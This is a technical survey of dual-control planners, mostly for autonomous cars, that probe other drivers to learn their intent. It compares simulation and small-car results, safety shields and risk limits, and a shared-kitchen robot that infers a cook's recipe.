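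In earlier tree planners, the branches and their probabilities did not depend on the robot's plan, so no plan could look more informative than another. Hu and Fisac draw random samples beforehand and rescale them during the optimisation, using the means and variances that the current plan implies. The predicted human reactions therefore change as the optimiser adjusts the robot's path, and a nudge that makes the branches more distinct lets the robot choose better actions afterwards.

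The tree would soon grow too large if it kept branching, so it branches for only a few steps. After that, each scenario continues as a single line, and observations no longer change the belief. Hu and Fisac call these later stages exploitation steps. Their illustration has two branching steps followed by four exploitation steps, so with two branches per node, the tree ends with 4 scenarios instead of 64. An ordinary nonlinear optimiser chooses all the actions at once, and the robot replans after every step.

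Limiting the number of branching steps can hide the benefit of a nudge, as the merging example shows. If each reaction took one step, a tree with a single branching step would give the first nudge no value when the penalty is 20, because the benefit appears only after the second reaction. Two branching steps would be enough to capture it.

Hu and Fisac prove that their policy has the dual effect, which means only that the robot's actions can change its uncertainty. The actions of a car with a passive planner can also change its uncertainty, by accident. Hu and Fisac's planner differs because it predicts this change, so it can choose actions to bring it about.

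### How well it worked in simulation

Hu and Fisac compared their planner with four others. One was an explicit dual planner that used Sadigh and colleagues' information term with a tuned weight. The other three had no dual effect: a scenario tree without belief updates from predicted observations, a certainty-equivalent planner, and a game-theoretic planner that inferred which equilibrium the human was playing and matched its own strategy to it. All five used the same cost functions and the same method for inferring intent.

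For each planner they tried several settings, varying the weight on avoiding collisions and the limits on acceleration, among others, and ran 100 simulated trials per setting. The trials differed in starting positions, random disturbances and how the human's hidden state changed. Plots of driving cost against collision rate showed that the dual planners achieved the better trade-off. The explicit planner also kept collisions low, but its driving cost was consistently higher than the implicit planner's, despite the tuning.

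Individual trials show where the difference came from. In one, the implicit planner approached the other car along the centre of the road, which drew out the driver's lane preference and left space on both sides. When the preference changed 6 seconds in, its car swerved right and avoided a collision. All the planners without a dual effect crashed in that trial. In another, the driver was willing to make room, and the implicit planner overtook within 6 seconds. The game-theoretic planner never inferred this and was still behind when the simulation ended at 10 seconds.

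The implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even at its least cautious setting. That would be a terrible safety record, and it reflects Hu and Fisac's choice to penalise collisions in these tests instead of ruling them out. The result supports the comparison between planners, but the simulated humans came from the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them, so the trials can't show how the method copes with a driver who behaves differently.

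It was also too slow. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds, and these were the average times each planner needed to compute one step on a desktop computer:

| Planner | One human (seconds) | Three humans (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0.333 | 0.775 |
| Scenario tree without dual effect | 0.184 | 1.37 |
| Explicit dual | 0.481 | 4.17 |
| Implicit dual | 0.478 | 4.03 |
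| Game-theoretic | 1.92 | 19.3 |

The implicit planner took more than twice the time available with one human, and 20 times the time available with three. A simulated world can pause while the planner computes, but a real car at motorway speed would travel about 14 metres in 0.478 seconds. Explicit dual control is usually preferred because it needs less computation, but here the two dual planners took almost the same time.

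### Using the expensive planner only when it matters

Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, ran a broader comparison on a one-lane ramp merge. Each planner faced 300 simulated encounters with a cautious driver and 300 with an aggressive one, and none caused a collision. The robust planner prepares for the worst the other driver could do. The non-reactive tree considers several possible futures but assumes the driver will not respond to the car, while the reactive tree also models the driver's response.

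| Planner | Merges ahead of the other car | Control effort | Driving cost (lower is better) | Time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.0% | 105.3 | 578.8 | 0.047 |
| Non-reactive tree | 4.6% | 54.1 | 314.8 | 0.324 |
| Reactive tree | 24.6% | 16.2 | 109.7 | 0.431 |
| Explicit dual | 47.3% | 22.9 | 80.6 | 0.434 |
| Implicit dual | 43.0% | 12.6 | 68.9 | 1.148 |
| Switching | 44.8% | 14.5 | 72.3 | 0.313 |

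About five-sixths of the reduction in cost from the non-reactive tree to the implicit dual planner came from predicting that the other driver would react. The rest came from planning to learn about the driver, which also nearly doubled how often the car merged ahead.

The explicit planner used almost twice the control effort of the implicit one, and Qi and colleagues say that it may start probing even when there is no need. It can do this because their information term rewards the car for being close to the other vehicle as long as the two driver types remain about equally likely, however little the car would gain from knowing which type it faces. Their explicit planner was much faster than the implicit one, unlike Hu and Fisac's, probably because they did not track the changing belief through its tree.

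Because strong interactions are rare in traffic, Qi and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose among the robust planner, the reactive tree and the implicit dual planner based on the cars' positions, speeds and current belief. They simulated over 10,000 situations and labelled each with the simplest planner whose score came within a set tolerance of the best. Training penalized the network more for choosing too simple a planner than for choosing one that was too elaborate. In tests, it picked the labelled planner 94.5% of the time.

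In one merge, the switching controller used the dual planner only 8.6% of the time. The car accelerated briefly at 0.6 seconds, the other driver yielded, and the belief about that driver quickly settled on "cautious". The reactive tree then held the car's speed, and the robust planner handled the last stretch before the merge. Across all simulated steps, the network selected the dual planner 1.4% of the time, the reactive tree 42.3% and the robust planner 56.3%. Driving cost was only slightly higher than with the dual planner throughout. At a simulated intersection, switching cut total computing time by 79.3%, and the car crossed first in 46.2% of runs, compared with 48.5% for the dual planner.

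The low share is consistent with the idea that information is usually worth little, but it also depends on a weight that Qi and colleagues chose. The score used for labelling included a bonus for merging ahead, so the weight on that bonus influenced how much the car probed, as a hand-set number did before. Switching also doesn't make the dual planner itself faster. The average computation time per step fell to 0.313 seconds, still well above the simulation's time step of 0.05 seconds, and the longest computations still came when the car was probing.

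The tree also covers very little time. Qi and colleagues planned 15 steps ahead, or three-quarters of a second, and branched for the first two, so their car accounted for what it could learn in only the next tenth of a second. A human driver takes much longer to notice a nudge and respond. The method succeeds in simulation because the modelled driver reacts immediately once the cars are close enough and the simulated drivers follow the same model as the planner.

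*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) keeps the same 15 steps and two branching steps but doubles the length of each step. It speeds up the optimisation with a graph neural network, a type of network suited to data about connected objects. In its merging episode, the car accelerates at 0.8 seconds to draw a response, temporarily departing from its preferred speed. Once the other driver yields, the car is confident enough to merge ahead at 5.2 seconds without braking. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) divides drivers into aggressive, neutral and cooperative. In its merging example, the probe at first raises the probability of "aggressive", and the belief moves towards "neutral" only after the driver has adjusted speed, so a car that acted on the early estimate would have misjudged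 the driver.

### A test on small cars

One of these planners, described in *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (Knaup, D'sa and colleagues, 2025), has run on physical vehicles. Instead of a scenario tree, it keeps a large sample of possible driver types, each with a weight, and predicts how the weights will change if the car follows a given plan. It then searches for a good plan with a form of diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The search starts from several of the previous step's best plans, adds noise to them and removes it in stages, moving each plan towards lower cost. Because it follows several plans at once, it can compare merging into different gaps. It needs no training, because the cost function gives the direction that a network would otherwise have to learn.

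Knaup and colleagues' formula for predicting the weights is questionable. Suppose the merging car has a belief of 0.8 after one successful nudge and is planning a second. The driver would slow with probability 0.68, raising the belief to 0.94, and otherwise the belief would drop to 0.5. The expected belief is still 0.8, because a robot with a correct model cannot expect its belief to rise or fall on average. The formula instead gives 0.86. It gives more weight to driver types that agree with the average prediction, without rescaling separately for each possible reaction, so the plan assumes the car will grow more confident in whichever type it already favours. Evidence that the method works must therefore come more from experiments than from the derivation.

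The experiments used model cars about a tenth of full size in an indoor laboratory. The automated car had roughly 15 metres to merge into a line of traffic whose gaps were too small to enter. In each trial one of two traffic cars, chosen at random, was friendly, and the merging car was not given this information. The researchers compared the diffusion planner with their earlier dual planner and a passive planner, running 12 trials of each.

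Both dual planners merged in every trial, while the passive planner merged in 7 of 12 (58%). If the diffusion planner and the passive planner were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 4% of the time. The diffusion planner averaged 4.3 metres to complete a merge, against 7.1 for the earlier dual planner and 10.5 for the passive one, counting each failure as 15 metres. All three kept about the same minimum distance from other cars. The dual planners accelerated harder, which Knaup and colleagues describe as a drawback of probing. The diffusion planner also ran 10 times a second on a small computer aboard the car, so it met the real-time requirement that the tree-based planners had failed to meet.

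The other "drivers" were less human than the description suggests, because nobody in the experiment was deciding whether to give way. An automatic system drove the traffic cars, and an operator widened the gap ahead of the friendly car if and only if the automated car was trying to merge there. This did test the planner against behaviour that its driver model had not generated, but a rule that always opens the gap after the right probe is about the most favourable one a probing car could meet.

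### Predicting a reaction to every candidate move

All the planners above rely on a simplified formula for how drivers behave. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a neural network that predicts traffic one step at a time, much as a language model predicts text. The planner generates many random variations of the car's current plan. To save time, it groups similar variations together, and for each group the network predicts several ways the surrounding vehicles might respond. The planner scores each variation on speed, progress and collision risk, then blends them, giving the most weight to those that score best.

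The planner has no explicit belief about driver types and no reward for information. Uncertainty affects the plan through the collision risk. If the network predicts that a driver might either yield or speed up, the driver's possible positions cover more of the road and the risk is higher. A move that makes the response clearer lowers the estimated risk. Mustafa and colleagues argue that the car therefore probes without being instructed to.

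Mustafa and colleagues tested this only in the nuPlan driving simulator, against four variants built from the same network and planner. At an on-ramp, their method had no collisions in 20 runs, while the variants collided in 10% to 25%. Several of those collisions happened because the variants overestimated the chance that the approaching car would give way. In left turns across oncoming traffic, the full method also had no collisions and got stuck in 5% of runs, while the variants collided in 5% to 10% and got stuck in 10% to 30%. Zero collisions in 20 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 14%. For merging into an adjacent lane, they report success rates of 75% for the full method and 37.5% to 62.5% for the variants. Some of those percentages are impossible with the stated 20 runs, though all of them would fit 16. They do not report how long each planning step took.

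Treating this as dual control has another problem. The planner favours moves that make other drivers predictable, even if those moves reveal nothing about them. The violent cut-in from the merging example could have a low estimated risk because nearly every driver brakes, but the car would learn nothing from it. The value of information depends on the car being able to choose differently after seeing the reaction. Each candidate plan here is one fixed path, so the car can do that only when it plans again.

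## Keeping a probe safe and knowing when to stop

In the one-dimensional version of the merging example, a full-metre nudge reveals far more than a half-metre one, but it also leaves less room if the driver does nothing. The car probes because it can't yet predict the driver, so it takes the risk when its predictions are poorest. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* starts from the premise that a robot can only stay safe relative to its own model of the person. The robot therefore needs to explore carefully, but it also has reason to explore, since a better model lets it work safely in more situations.

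The simplest protection is a soft penalty for predicted collisions, which the planner weighs against the information it expects to gain. Sadigh and colleagues' planner includes such a penalty in its ordinary reward. If the penalty for a collision is 10 units and the information from a nudge is worth 0.278, the planner still favours the nudge until it adds nearly 2.8 percentage points to the probability of a collision. Chinchali, Livingston and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-objective optimal control for proactive decision making with temporal logic models*, criticised Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 method for including no safety constraints when it selects a probe.

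A chance constraint sets a ceiling on the predicted probability of harm:

P(collision) ≤ δ

The planner discards any plan whose collision risk is above the ceiling, however much the plan would reveal. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, object that a plan below the ceiling can still end in a collision when the person does something the model considers unlikely. A car that merged 1,000 times with a 1% collision risk each time would have about ten collisions. The ceiling is also the same for a scrape and a high-speed crash.

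### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose the merging car simulates 20 equally likely reactions to a gentle nudge and 20 to a sharp one. For each reaction, it records the spare gap, which is the distance between the cars minus the minimum safe distance. A negative gap means the cars came too close.

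| | Gentle nudge | Sharp nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Spare gap in 18 of the reactions (metres) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spare gap in the other two | −0.1 and −0.3 | −0.1 and −1.9 |
| Average over all 20 | 1.78 | 1.88 |
| Probability of coming too close | 10% | 10% |
| CVaR at α = 10% | −0.2 | −1.0 |

The sharp nudge has the better average, and a chance constraint gives the same result for both probes. CVaR gives different results because it averages the two worst reactions in each column.

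*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* applies this measure to probing. For each way the driver might behave, the planner simulates 100 futures and caps the average cost of the worst five. It succeeded in 96% of 500 simulated merges and 94% of 500 intersection crossings. A planner that limited risk without probing succeeded in 87% and 84%, and the better of two planners that probed without limiting tail risk succeeded in 92% and 88%. The car also left smaller gaps than it did with any of the other planners, which the researchers describe as deliberate. They give no separate collision rate but report crashes in dense, fast traffic, where the probes did not reveal enough about aggressive drivers. The simulated drivers also reacted deterministically, so the results show little about the rare human behaviour that a limit on the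 worst outcomes is meant to guard against.

The cap can also fail to keep the car safe. The planner computes one control for each way the driver might behave, applies the cap to each, and then has the car carry out their average, weighted by its belief about the driver. The average of safe controls can be unsafe. If the car should accelerate ahead of a yielding driver and brake behind an aggressive one, and it considers the two equally likely, it would hold its speed and stay alongside. The printed probing formula also has the wrong sign, since a planner that minimised it would choose the actions that leave it most uncertain.

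### Overriding an unsafe plan

Shielding does not rely on probabilities. A separate safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and substitutes a fallback if the action could lead to trouble. Hu and colleagues build one from a failure set and a safe set. In their overtaking example, failure means that the two cars are within 5.5 metres of each other along the road and 2 metres across it, or that the automated car has left the road. The safe set contains the situations from which a fallback manoeuvre can avoid failure forever, whatever the other driver does within assumed physical limits. The filter then applies this rule:

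action = the planned action, if no possible human action could take the cars out of the safe set at the next step

action = the fallback, otherwise

A car that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, even if its planner is bad or its belief about the driver is wrong. This guarantee depends on accurate measurements of both cars and correct assumptions about the limits of what the driver can do. Assuming wider limits makes the shield more trustworthy but causes it to override more actions, and the most revealing nudges are among the most likely to be overridden.

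Fallback manoeuvres tend to be abrupt because they are designed only for safety. A planner that ignores the shield keeps proposing efficient paths that the shield then interrupts. SHARP includes the shield's override rule in the planner's predictions, so the planner accounts for the driving cost of any emergency manoeuvre a plan is likely to trigger. Hu and colleagues tested it in simulated overtaking and intersection scenarios, each with 50 human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and found that it reduced driving cost by an average of at least 16% compared with another planner using the same shield.

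To keep the calculation fast, SHARP assumes that the other driver does not react to the car. This is cautious, but it rules out deliberate probing. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption and combines SHARP with implicit dual control. The two need coordinating because if the shield intervenes halfway through a nudge, the other driver reacts to an emergency manoeuvre instead of the nudge, and the planner does not get the information it expected.

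They illustrated this with one-tenth-scale cars. One car tried to overtake another, which they had programmed to make way once the first came close enough. A planner without a shield had no guarantee against a collision. A planner that anticipated its shield but did not probe was too cautious and never completed the overtaking. A planner that probed without anticipating its shield overtook aggressively and set off emergency overrides in near misses. The combined planner overtook with a better balance of safety and efficiency. They ran each planner only once, against a car that would always cooperate, so the experiment shows that probing and shielding can conflict but does not measure how often the combined planner resolves the conflict.

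### Deciding that enough is known

A shield limits the danger of each probe but doesn't determine when the car should stop probing. An implicit dual planner like Hu and Fisac's is meant to stop once learning more would no longer improve its expected performance. A planner with an explicit reward for information needs some other criterion for stopping.

Chinchali and colleagues penalize the car for each probe. They write probes in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Each probe pairs a request with a response that a certain kind of person should give within a fixed time. In their merging example, a driver in a hurry should get a certain proportion further along the road than the automated car within six seconds. The car accelerates, checks which statements the driver's response satisfies, and updates its belief from these yes-or-no results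 instead of from the whole trajectory. The same language can express safety rules, such as one that lets the cars swap lanes only when the gap between them exceeds a set distance.

The reward for a probe is the fall in entropy minus a penalty for probing, each with its own weight, much like Sadigh and colleagues' objective. The car stops probing when the expected fall in entropy no longer outweighs the penalty.

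Chinchali and colleagues also proved that, without discounting, a given number of probes earns the same expected total reward whether they happen early or late. But a car that learns the driver's type after merging learns it too late to use. If the reward instead measures at every step how far the car's belief is from the truth, probing first is best. Designers can use that version only in simulation, where they know the driver's true type.

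Probes can also carry a higher penalty when the car is unsure. In another example, a cart signals to pedestrians whether it is safe to cross, and a mistaken "safe" could cause an accident. The penalty for each signal falls by half as the cart becomes certain. In simulation, the cart first signalled "safe", which had the higher penalty, while heavy traffic kept it from merging anyway. It then switched to "unsafe", which had a lower penalty, and stopped signalling once it had identified the pedestrian as cautious.

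The merging test was a single successful run with synthetic drivers. The driver's true type was not among the car's candidates, but one candidate was almost identical, and the car's belief settled on it. The car accelerated for about two seconds, then slowed to let the driver go ahead. Chinchali and colleagues thought that a real vehicle would also need a conservative fallback policy for when people deviate significantly from the learned models.

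### A safety margin that narrows as the car learns

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, use one quantity to decide both how much to probe and how much room to leave. They describe the driver by a single number on a scale from cooperative to aggressive, and the car holds a Gaussian belief about it with variance v. Clarity is

β = 1 / (1 + v)

Here β is clarity and is unrelated to the β in the noisily rational model. A clarity of 1 means that the car has no uncertainty about the driver's characteristic. The planner adds a penalty of λ · (1 − β), averaged over the steps of the plan, which favors plans that will raise clarity. The penalty shrinks as the car's belief becomes more certain.

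The same variance widens the safety margin. At α = 5%, the CVaR of the predicted spare gap must satisfy

CVaR ≥ h_safe + κ · v

where h_safe is the basic margin and κ sets how much uncertainty widens it. For a Gaussian gap, this CVaR is the mean minus about 2.06 standard deviations. If the condition held exactly, the predicted probability of breaching the safe distance would be below about 2% at each step.

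The one-dimensional merging example shows both effects. The car starts with a variance of 0.56 in its estimate of the strength of the driver's reaction, and it makes one-metre nudges. The example uses invented values of 1 metre for the basic margin and 2 for κ.

| Nudges so far | Variance | Clarity | Clarity gained by the last nudge | Required CVaR (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 | – | 2.1 |
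| 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.095 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.055 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.036 | 1.4 |

Leaving aside the averaging over steps, if each nudge lowers the driving reward by 0.05, the car nudges twice and then stops when λ is 1, and never nudges when λ is 0.5. The weight therefore decides where probing ends, much as a threshold would, although Wang and colleagues emphasise that no threshold or switching rule is needed. Returns also fade under the entropy reward as the belief sharpens. Clarity, however, depends on the units of the driver's characteristic. Measuring the reaction on a scale ten times finer would multiply the variance by 100 and cut the starting clarity from 0.64 to 0.02, unless the designers adjusted the weights to match.

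Low clarity about another driver makes probing more useful but leaves the car less room for it. Wang and colleagues therefore make the safety condition soft, so the planner can fall short of the safety margin for a set penalty. They also limit how quickly the car may use up its spare margin, and loosen that limit as clarity rises. But if the car has already fallen short, the same rule requires it to recover a smaller share of the missing margin at each step when clarity is low, so a car that is too close to a poorly understood driver may recover more slowly.

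### What the bound covers

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on what the car will pay for information. Let J be the planner's cost without the clarity penalty, u* the plan that the car chooses, and u⁰ the plan that it would have chosen without the penalty. Then

0 ≤ J(u*) − J(u⁰) ≤ λ · (1 − β) + ε

where ε is the solver's error. The proof is short. The car accepts a more expensive plan only if the clarity penalty falls by at least as much, apart from the solver's error, and the penalty can't fall by more than its present size. At a clarity of 0.64 and λ = 1, probing can add at most 0.36 to the planned cost. After one full nudge the limit is 0.26.

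The same argument would apply to any reward for information that has a maximum, including expected entropy reduction. The limit applies to the cost that the planner predicts with its own model. J adds up departures from the desired speed, control effort, progress and penalties for safety shortfalls, so a limit of 0.36 on J does not correspond to a specific distance or collision probability, and part of that cost can come from a smaller gap.

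A broader theorem compares the car with one that has the same planner but knows the driver's true characteristic. Over T replanning steps, the expected gap in planned cost is at most

C₁ · A + C₂ · √(T · A) + the total solver error

where A is the expected sum of 1 − β over those steps and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Per step, the gap shrinks to zero if the remaining ambiguity and the solver error do. That condition is an assumption, and a merge that lasts six seconds leaves little time to approach the limit. If ambiguity averaged 0.16, about the level in the merging simulations, the square-root term would still contribute 0.4 · C₂ per step. The comparison also restarts from the car's actual position at every step, so it leaves out the possibility that a better-informed car would have got into a better position earlier.

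Both results assume that the driver's characteristic stays fixed. The theorem also needs a calibrated variance, meaning that the average squared error of the car's estimate is no larger than v. In Wang and colleagues' filter, the predicted variance depends on the car's plan and the quality of its sensors, not on whether the driver's reactions fit the model. In the earlier two-type example, a surprising reaction could push the car's entropy back up to one bit. Here clarity can keep rising and the margin can keep shrinking even when the driver's reactions make no sense under the model, a case the theorem excludes by assuming calibration.

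### Results in simulation

Wang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations, testing five planners 500 times in each of two scenarios, lane merging and an intersection without signals. One rival planner limits CVaR but does not model the driver's characteristic. The others are versions of Sadigh and colleagues' information-gathering planner, Knaup and colleagues' earlier dual planner, and a dual planner with shielding that follows Hu and Fisac. Each cell gives the merging result first, then the intersection result.

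| Planner | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Average time to finish (seconds) | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity-based | 94.6 / 93.2 | 1.2 / 1.4 | 5.97 / 7.45 | 0.32 / 0.65 |
| Knaup's earlier dual planner | 92.6 / 91.6 | 1.4 / 1.6 | 5.50 / 6.48 | 0.08 / 0.26 |
| Dual planner with shielding | 91.4 / 90.4 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 5.73 / 8.65 | 0.82 / 2.12 |
| Sadigh-style information gathering | 86.6 / 84.4 | 3.0 / 3.2 | 5.72 / 7.14 | 1.24 / 1.35 |
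| CVaR without a driver model | 85.6 / 82.6 | 3.2 / 3.8 | 6.06 / 7.80 | 0.54 / 0.49 |

The clarity-based planner has the best success and collision rates in both settings, but its lead over the other dual planners is small. In merging, it collided 6 times in 500 runs, against 7 for Knaup's planner and 8 for the shielded planner. If the clarity-based planner and Knaup's were equally good, a difference in merging success at least as large as the observed one would occur about one time in five. Knaup's planner also finished sooner, and it ran with the parameter values from its original paper, while Wang and colleagues tuned the other three rivals for these tests. The clarity-based planner's lead over the planner with no driver model is clearer. The Sadigh-style planner reached the same clarity, 0.616, in essentially every run and used the least control effort, so this version may have done little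 probing.

A large CVaR margin didn't guarantee few collisions. In merging, the planner without a driver model had the largest worst-case margin, 2.1 metres compared with 1.5 for the clarity-based planner, but it collided more than twice as often.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of their planner in another 2,880 runs to separate the effects of probing from those of the adaptive margin. In these runs, they varied the uncertainty, the sensor noise and the driver's aggressiveness.

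| Version | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best estimate as the truth | 78.4 | 5.6 | 5.01 |
| Fixed CVaR margin | 86.7 | 0.5 | 7.92 |
| Probes, without the adaptive margin | 88.2 | 2.1 | 6.21 |
| Full planner | 92.9 | 0.9 | 5.63 |

The version with a fixed safety margin collided least. With probing and a margin that narrowed as the human's intent became clearer, the car finished more often and more than two seconds sooner, but collided slightly more often. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a collision matters compared with a missed merge, which would differ between a car on a motorway and a slow delivery cart.

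All of these runs involved two vehicles and a driver whose characteristic never changed. The planner is also currently too slow to use on the road. It took 0.32 seconds to plan each step of a merge and 0.65 seconds at the intersection, while the simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds.

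## Drawing out a person's goal during shared work

A car that nudges towards a driver who won't yield loses perhaps half a second when it moves back, but a robot that shares a task with someone can also waste that person's work. If a kitchen robot tips the onions into a pan to see how the cook reacts, and the cook was making a salad, the cook has to fetch more onions. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) therefore look for probes that are also useful work. Their planner steers the task towards critical decision points, states in which people with different goals would take different next actions. Their robot doesn't ask the cook, partly because an answer such as "oatmeal" doesn't settle the toppings, the liquid or the order of the steps.

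### Finding the revealing moment

The robot starts with a finite list of goals and a bank of policies for each one. A policy gives the probability of each next action in a given situation, and one goal needs several because people make the same dish in different orders. To predict a person with goal g, the robot averages over that goal's bank:

π̄_g(a | s, H) = (1/n) Σ π_g^i(a | s, H)

Here s is the present state, H is the history of actions so far and n is the number of policies in the bank. This average replaces the noisily rational model in Bayes' rule. It also gives a score for how much the goals disagree about what the person will do next:

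M(s, H) = Σ over pairs of goals of D(π̄_g, π̄_g′)

D is a distance between two sets of probabilities, such as total variation, which is 0 when the two predictions match and 1 when they have no action in common. A state counts as a critical decision point when M exceeds a threshold.

The score depends on which distance the designer picks. In Ghose and colleagues' illustration, four goals call for moves in four different directions, and they score the state 4. Adding up total variation over the six pairs of goals would give 6. The score of 4 fits another measure they allow, which counts the policies that diverge.

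Suppose a robot and a cook have fetched everything that a salad and a stew have in common except the salt, and the robot considers the two dishes equally likely. It has three possible moves. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Robot's move | Useful for | A salad-maker's next action | A stew-maker's next action | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the salt | Both | Onions into the bowl 0.8, fetch a spoon 0.2 | Onions into the pan 0.8, fetch a spoon 0.2 | 0.8 |
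| Turn on the stove | Stew | Fetch the salt 0.8, onions into the bowl 0.2 | Fetch the salt 0.8, onions into the pan 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tip the onions into the pan | Stew | Fetch more onions 1.0 | Add more to the pan 1.0 | 1.0 |

A robot that fetches the salt helps the cook with whichever dish they are making. It also completes the last step the possible dishes share, so the cook's next action will probably reveal the dish. Ghose and colleagues' planner relies on the person being left with the specific jobs when the robot does the general ones. In their salad-and-stew example, the cook adds kale, but their recipe list includes kale in salads and not in stews, so a cook who had fetched kale would already have revealed the dish.

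Tipping in the onions would reveal even more, but half the time it would spoil the cook's plan. The planner therefore needs a cost that rewards both general usefulness and informativeness. For the three moves, a simple version is

cost = −(share of the dishes that the move helps) − w · (disagreement)

With w = 1, the costs are −1.8 for the salt, −0.7 for the stove and −1.5 for the onions, so the robot picks the salt, which has the lowest cost. If w is above 2.5, it tips in the onions. Ghose and colleagues chose their weights by experiment and gave informativeness 10 times the weight of generality, but they measured both on different scales from the ones used here, so the two ratios are not comparable.

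The robot minimises a cost, so informative states have to lower it. The paper's printed formula instead adds a generality score to a measure of how much the person's next actions would change the robot's belief. A robot that minimised this sum would avoid both useful and revealing moves, and in the example it would turn on the stove. The code may have the right sign for the belief term even though the formula doesn't, because the paper also describes measuring the change in belief with cosine similarity, which gets smaller as two beliefs diverge.

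To look further ahead, Ghose and colleagues' planner builds a tree that alternates the robot's moves with the person's likely replies. It scores the state at the end of each branch and moves toward the best one, replanning after each of the person's actions as in model predictive control. The planner picks the single best branch, so it can favour a move because of a reply the person may not give. Hu and Fisac's scenario tree instead weighted each of the driver's reactions by its probability.

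### Thirty recipes

In the simulation, a robot and a simulated cook alternated single actions, with the cook always going first, to make one of 30 dishes, which were versions of pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothie and parfait. Ghose and colleagues generated 10,000 valid sequences of steps for each recipe and trained a neural network to guess the dish from a sequence. The network guessed correctly for 83.86% of the sequences held back from training. To limit the size of its search tree, the planner considered only the five most likely actions at each step and looked four steps ahead, which gives at most 625 branches.

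They compared their planner with three others. The first adapted the information-gain planner that Sadigh and colleagues built for cars. The second used critical decision points but ignored the history of the task. The third, Bayesian Delegation, comes from *Too many cooks* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) and lets several agents coordinate without a central controller. Each agent infers from the others' actions which part of the job they have taken on, then decides whether to join in or work on something else.

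The dishes took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted one.

| Planner | Extra steps | Robot turns wasted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with history | 0.70 | 7% |
| Information-gain maximization | 7.02 | 55% |
| Critical decision points, without history | 9.46 | 67% |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 74% |

The last column assumes that the robot and the cook took equal numbers of turns and that the cook wasted none. By that estimate, the robot with Bayesian Delegation did useful work on only about a quarter of its turns. Ghose and colleagues' robot usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task, though such a guess can be luck. Its last wrong guess came around the midpoint, also earlier than with the other planners.

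History matters in cooking because an action that makes sense by itself can be useless after earlier actions. The planner without history had the robot fetch a glass and a mixing spoon, which no recipe on the list uses together.

Ghose and colleagues also tested each half of the cost separately, and the full cost did better than either half on every measure. With only the generality term, the robot predicted the dish well but wasted many steps. With only the informativeness term, it wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly, and they describe it as choosing whatever helped the person most at that moment. A robot seeking information should instead have predicted well and wasted more steps. One possible explanation is that the program rewarded moves that left the belief unchanged, as the printed formula does if taken literally. The generality term would then have been the main thing drawing out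 the cook's goal, by using up the shared steps.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Bayesian Delegation was a poor fit for this test. The method assumes that agents act at the same time and can work on the same sub-task, and neither was possible in the simulated kitchen. Ghose and colleagues adapted it to alternating turns, let it look two steps ahead instead of four, and rewarded it for actions that suited the single most likely recipe, which is often wrong early in a task. The adapted version's score is therefore weak evidence of how the original would perform on the problem it was designed for, where Wang, Wu and colleagues found it outperformed the alternatives they tried.

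The information-gain planner was a closer comparison because it used the same four-step tree and the same neural network for guessing dishes. Ghose and colleagues attribute its losses to a preference for immediate information, which is odd because it looked as far ahead as their own planner. A likelier cause is the task part of its objective, which rewarded actions that fitted the most likely dish and penalised others, whereas their planner favoured actions that suited many dishes. In the salad-and-stew example, the information-gain planner could make the robot turn on the stove as soon as stew became slightly more likely, while theirs would make it fetch the salt. They did not test an information-gain planner that also favoured steps shared by many dishes, which would have shown whether critical decision points add anything beyond that preference.

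The two measures of information are also more similar than they first appear. Ghose and colleagues see it as an advantage that their disagreement score does not depend on the robot's current belief, since a planner guided by its own uncertainty may explore states that reveal nothing about the true goal. In the example, fetching the salt has a disagreement of 0.8 and an information gain of 0.8 bits when the dishes are equally likely. If the robot is already 95% sure of the salad, the disagreement stays at 0.8 while the information gain falls to 0.23 bits. A planner using the fixed score would keep arranging tests whose answers it could already guess. But in the cooking version, Ghose and colleagues calculate informativeness by comparing the belief from past actions with the belief from possible future ones, so the result depends on the robot's belief again.

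All the planners also relied on a network trained only on correct recipes, so once a robot put the wrong thing in the wrong place, it faced a situation unlike anything in the training data. Ghose and colleagues observed that Bayesian Delegation's early mistakes compounded and made the dish harder to identify. The test probably magnified the difference between planners that commit early and those that wait.

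### On a real robot

Ghose and colleagues then ran the four planners on a robot arm in a mock kitchen with artificial food, coloured beads for liquids and appliances that made no heat. One of the researchers played the cook and described each action aloud so that the robot did not have to recognise it on camera. The cook always began with the same action, to avoid giving the dish away at the start. These are the extra steps in the two case studies:

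| Planner | Kale tomato smoothie | Nut chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with history | 1 | 3 |
| Critical decision points, without history | 7 | 8 |
| Information-gain maximization | 7 | 8 |
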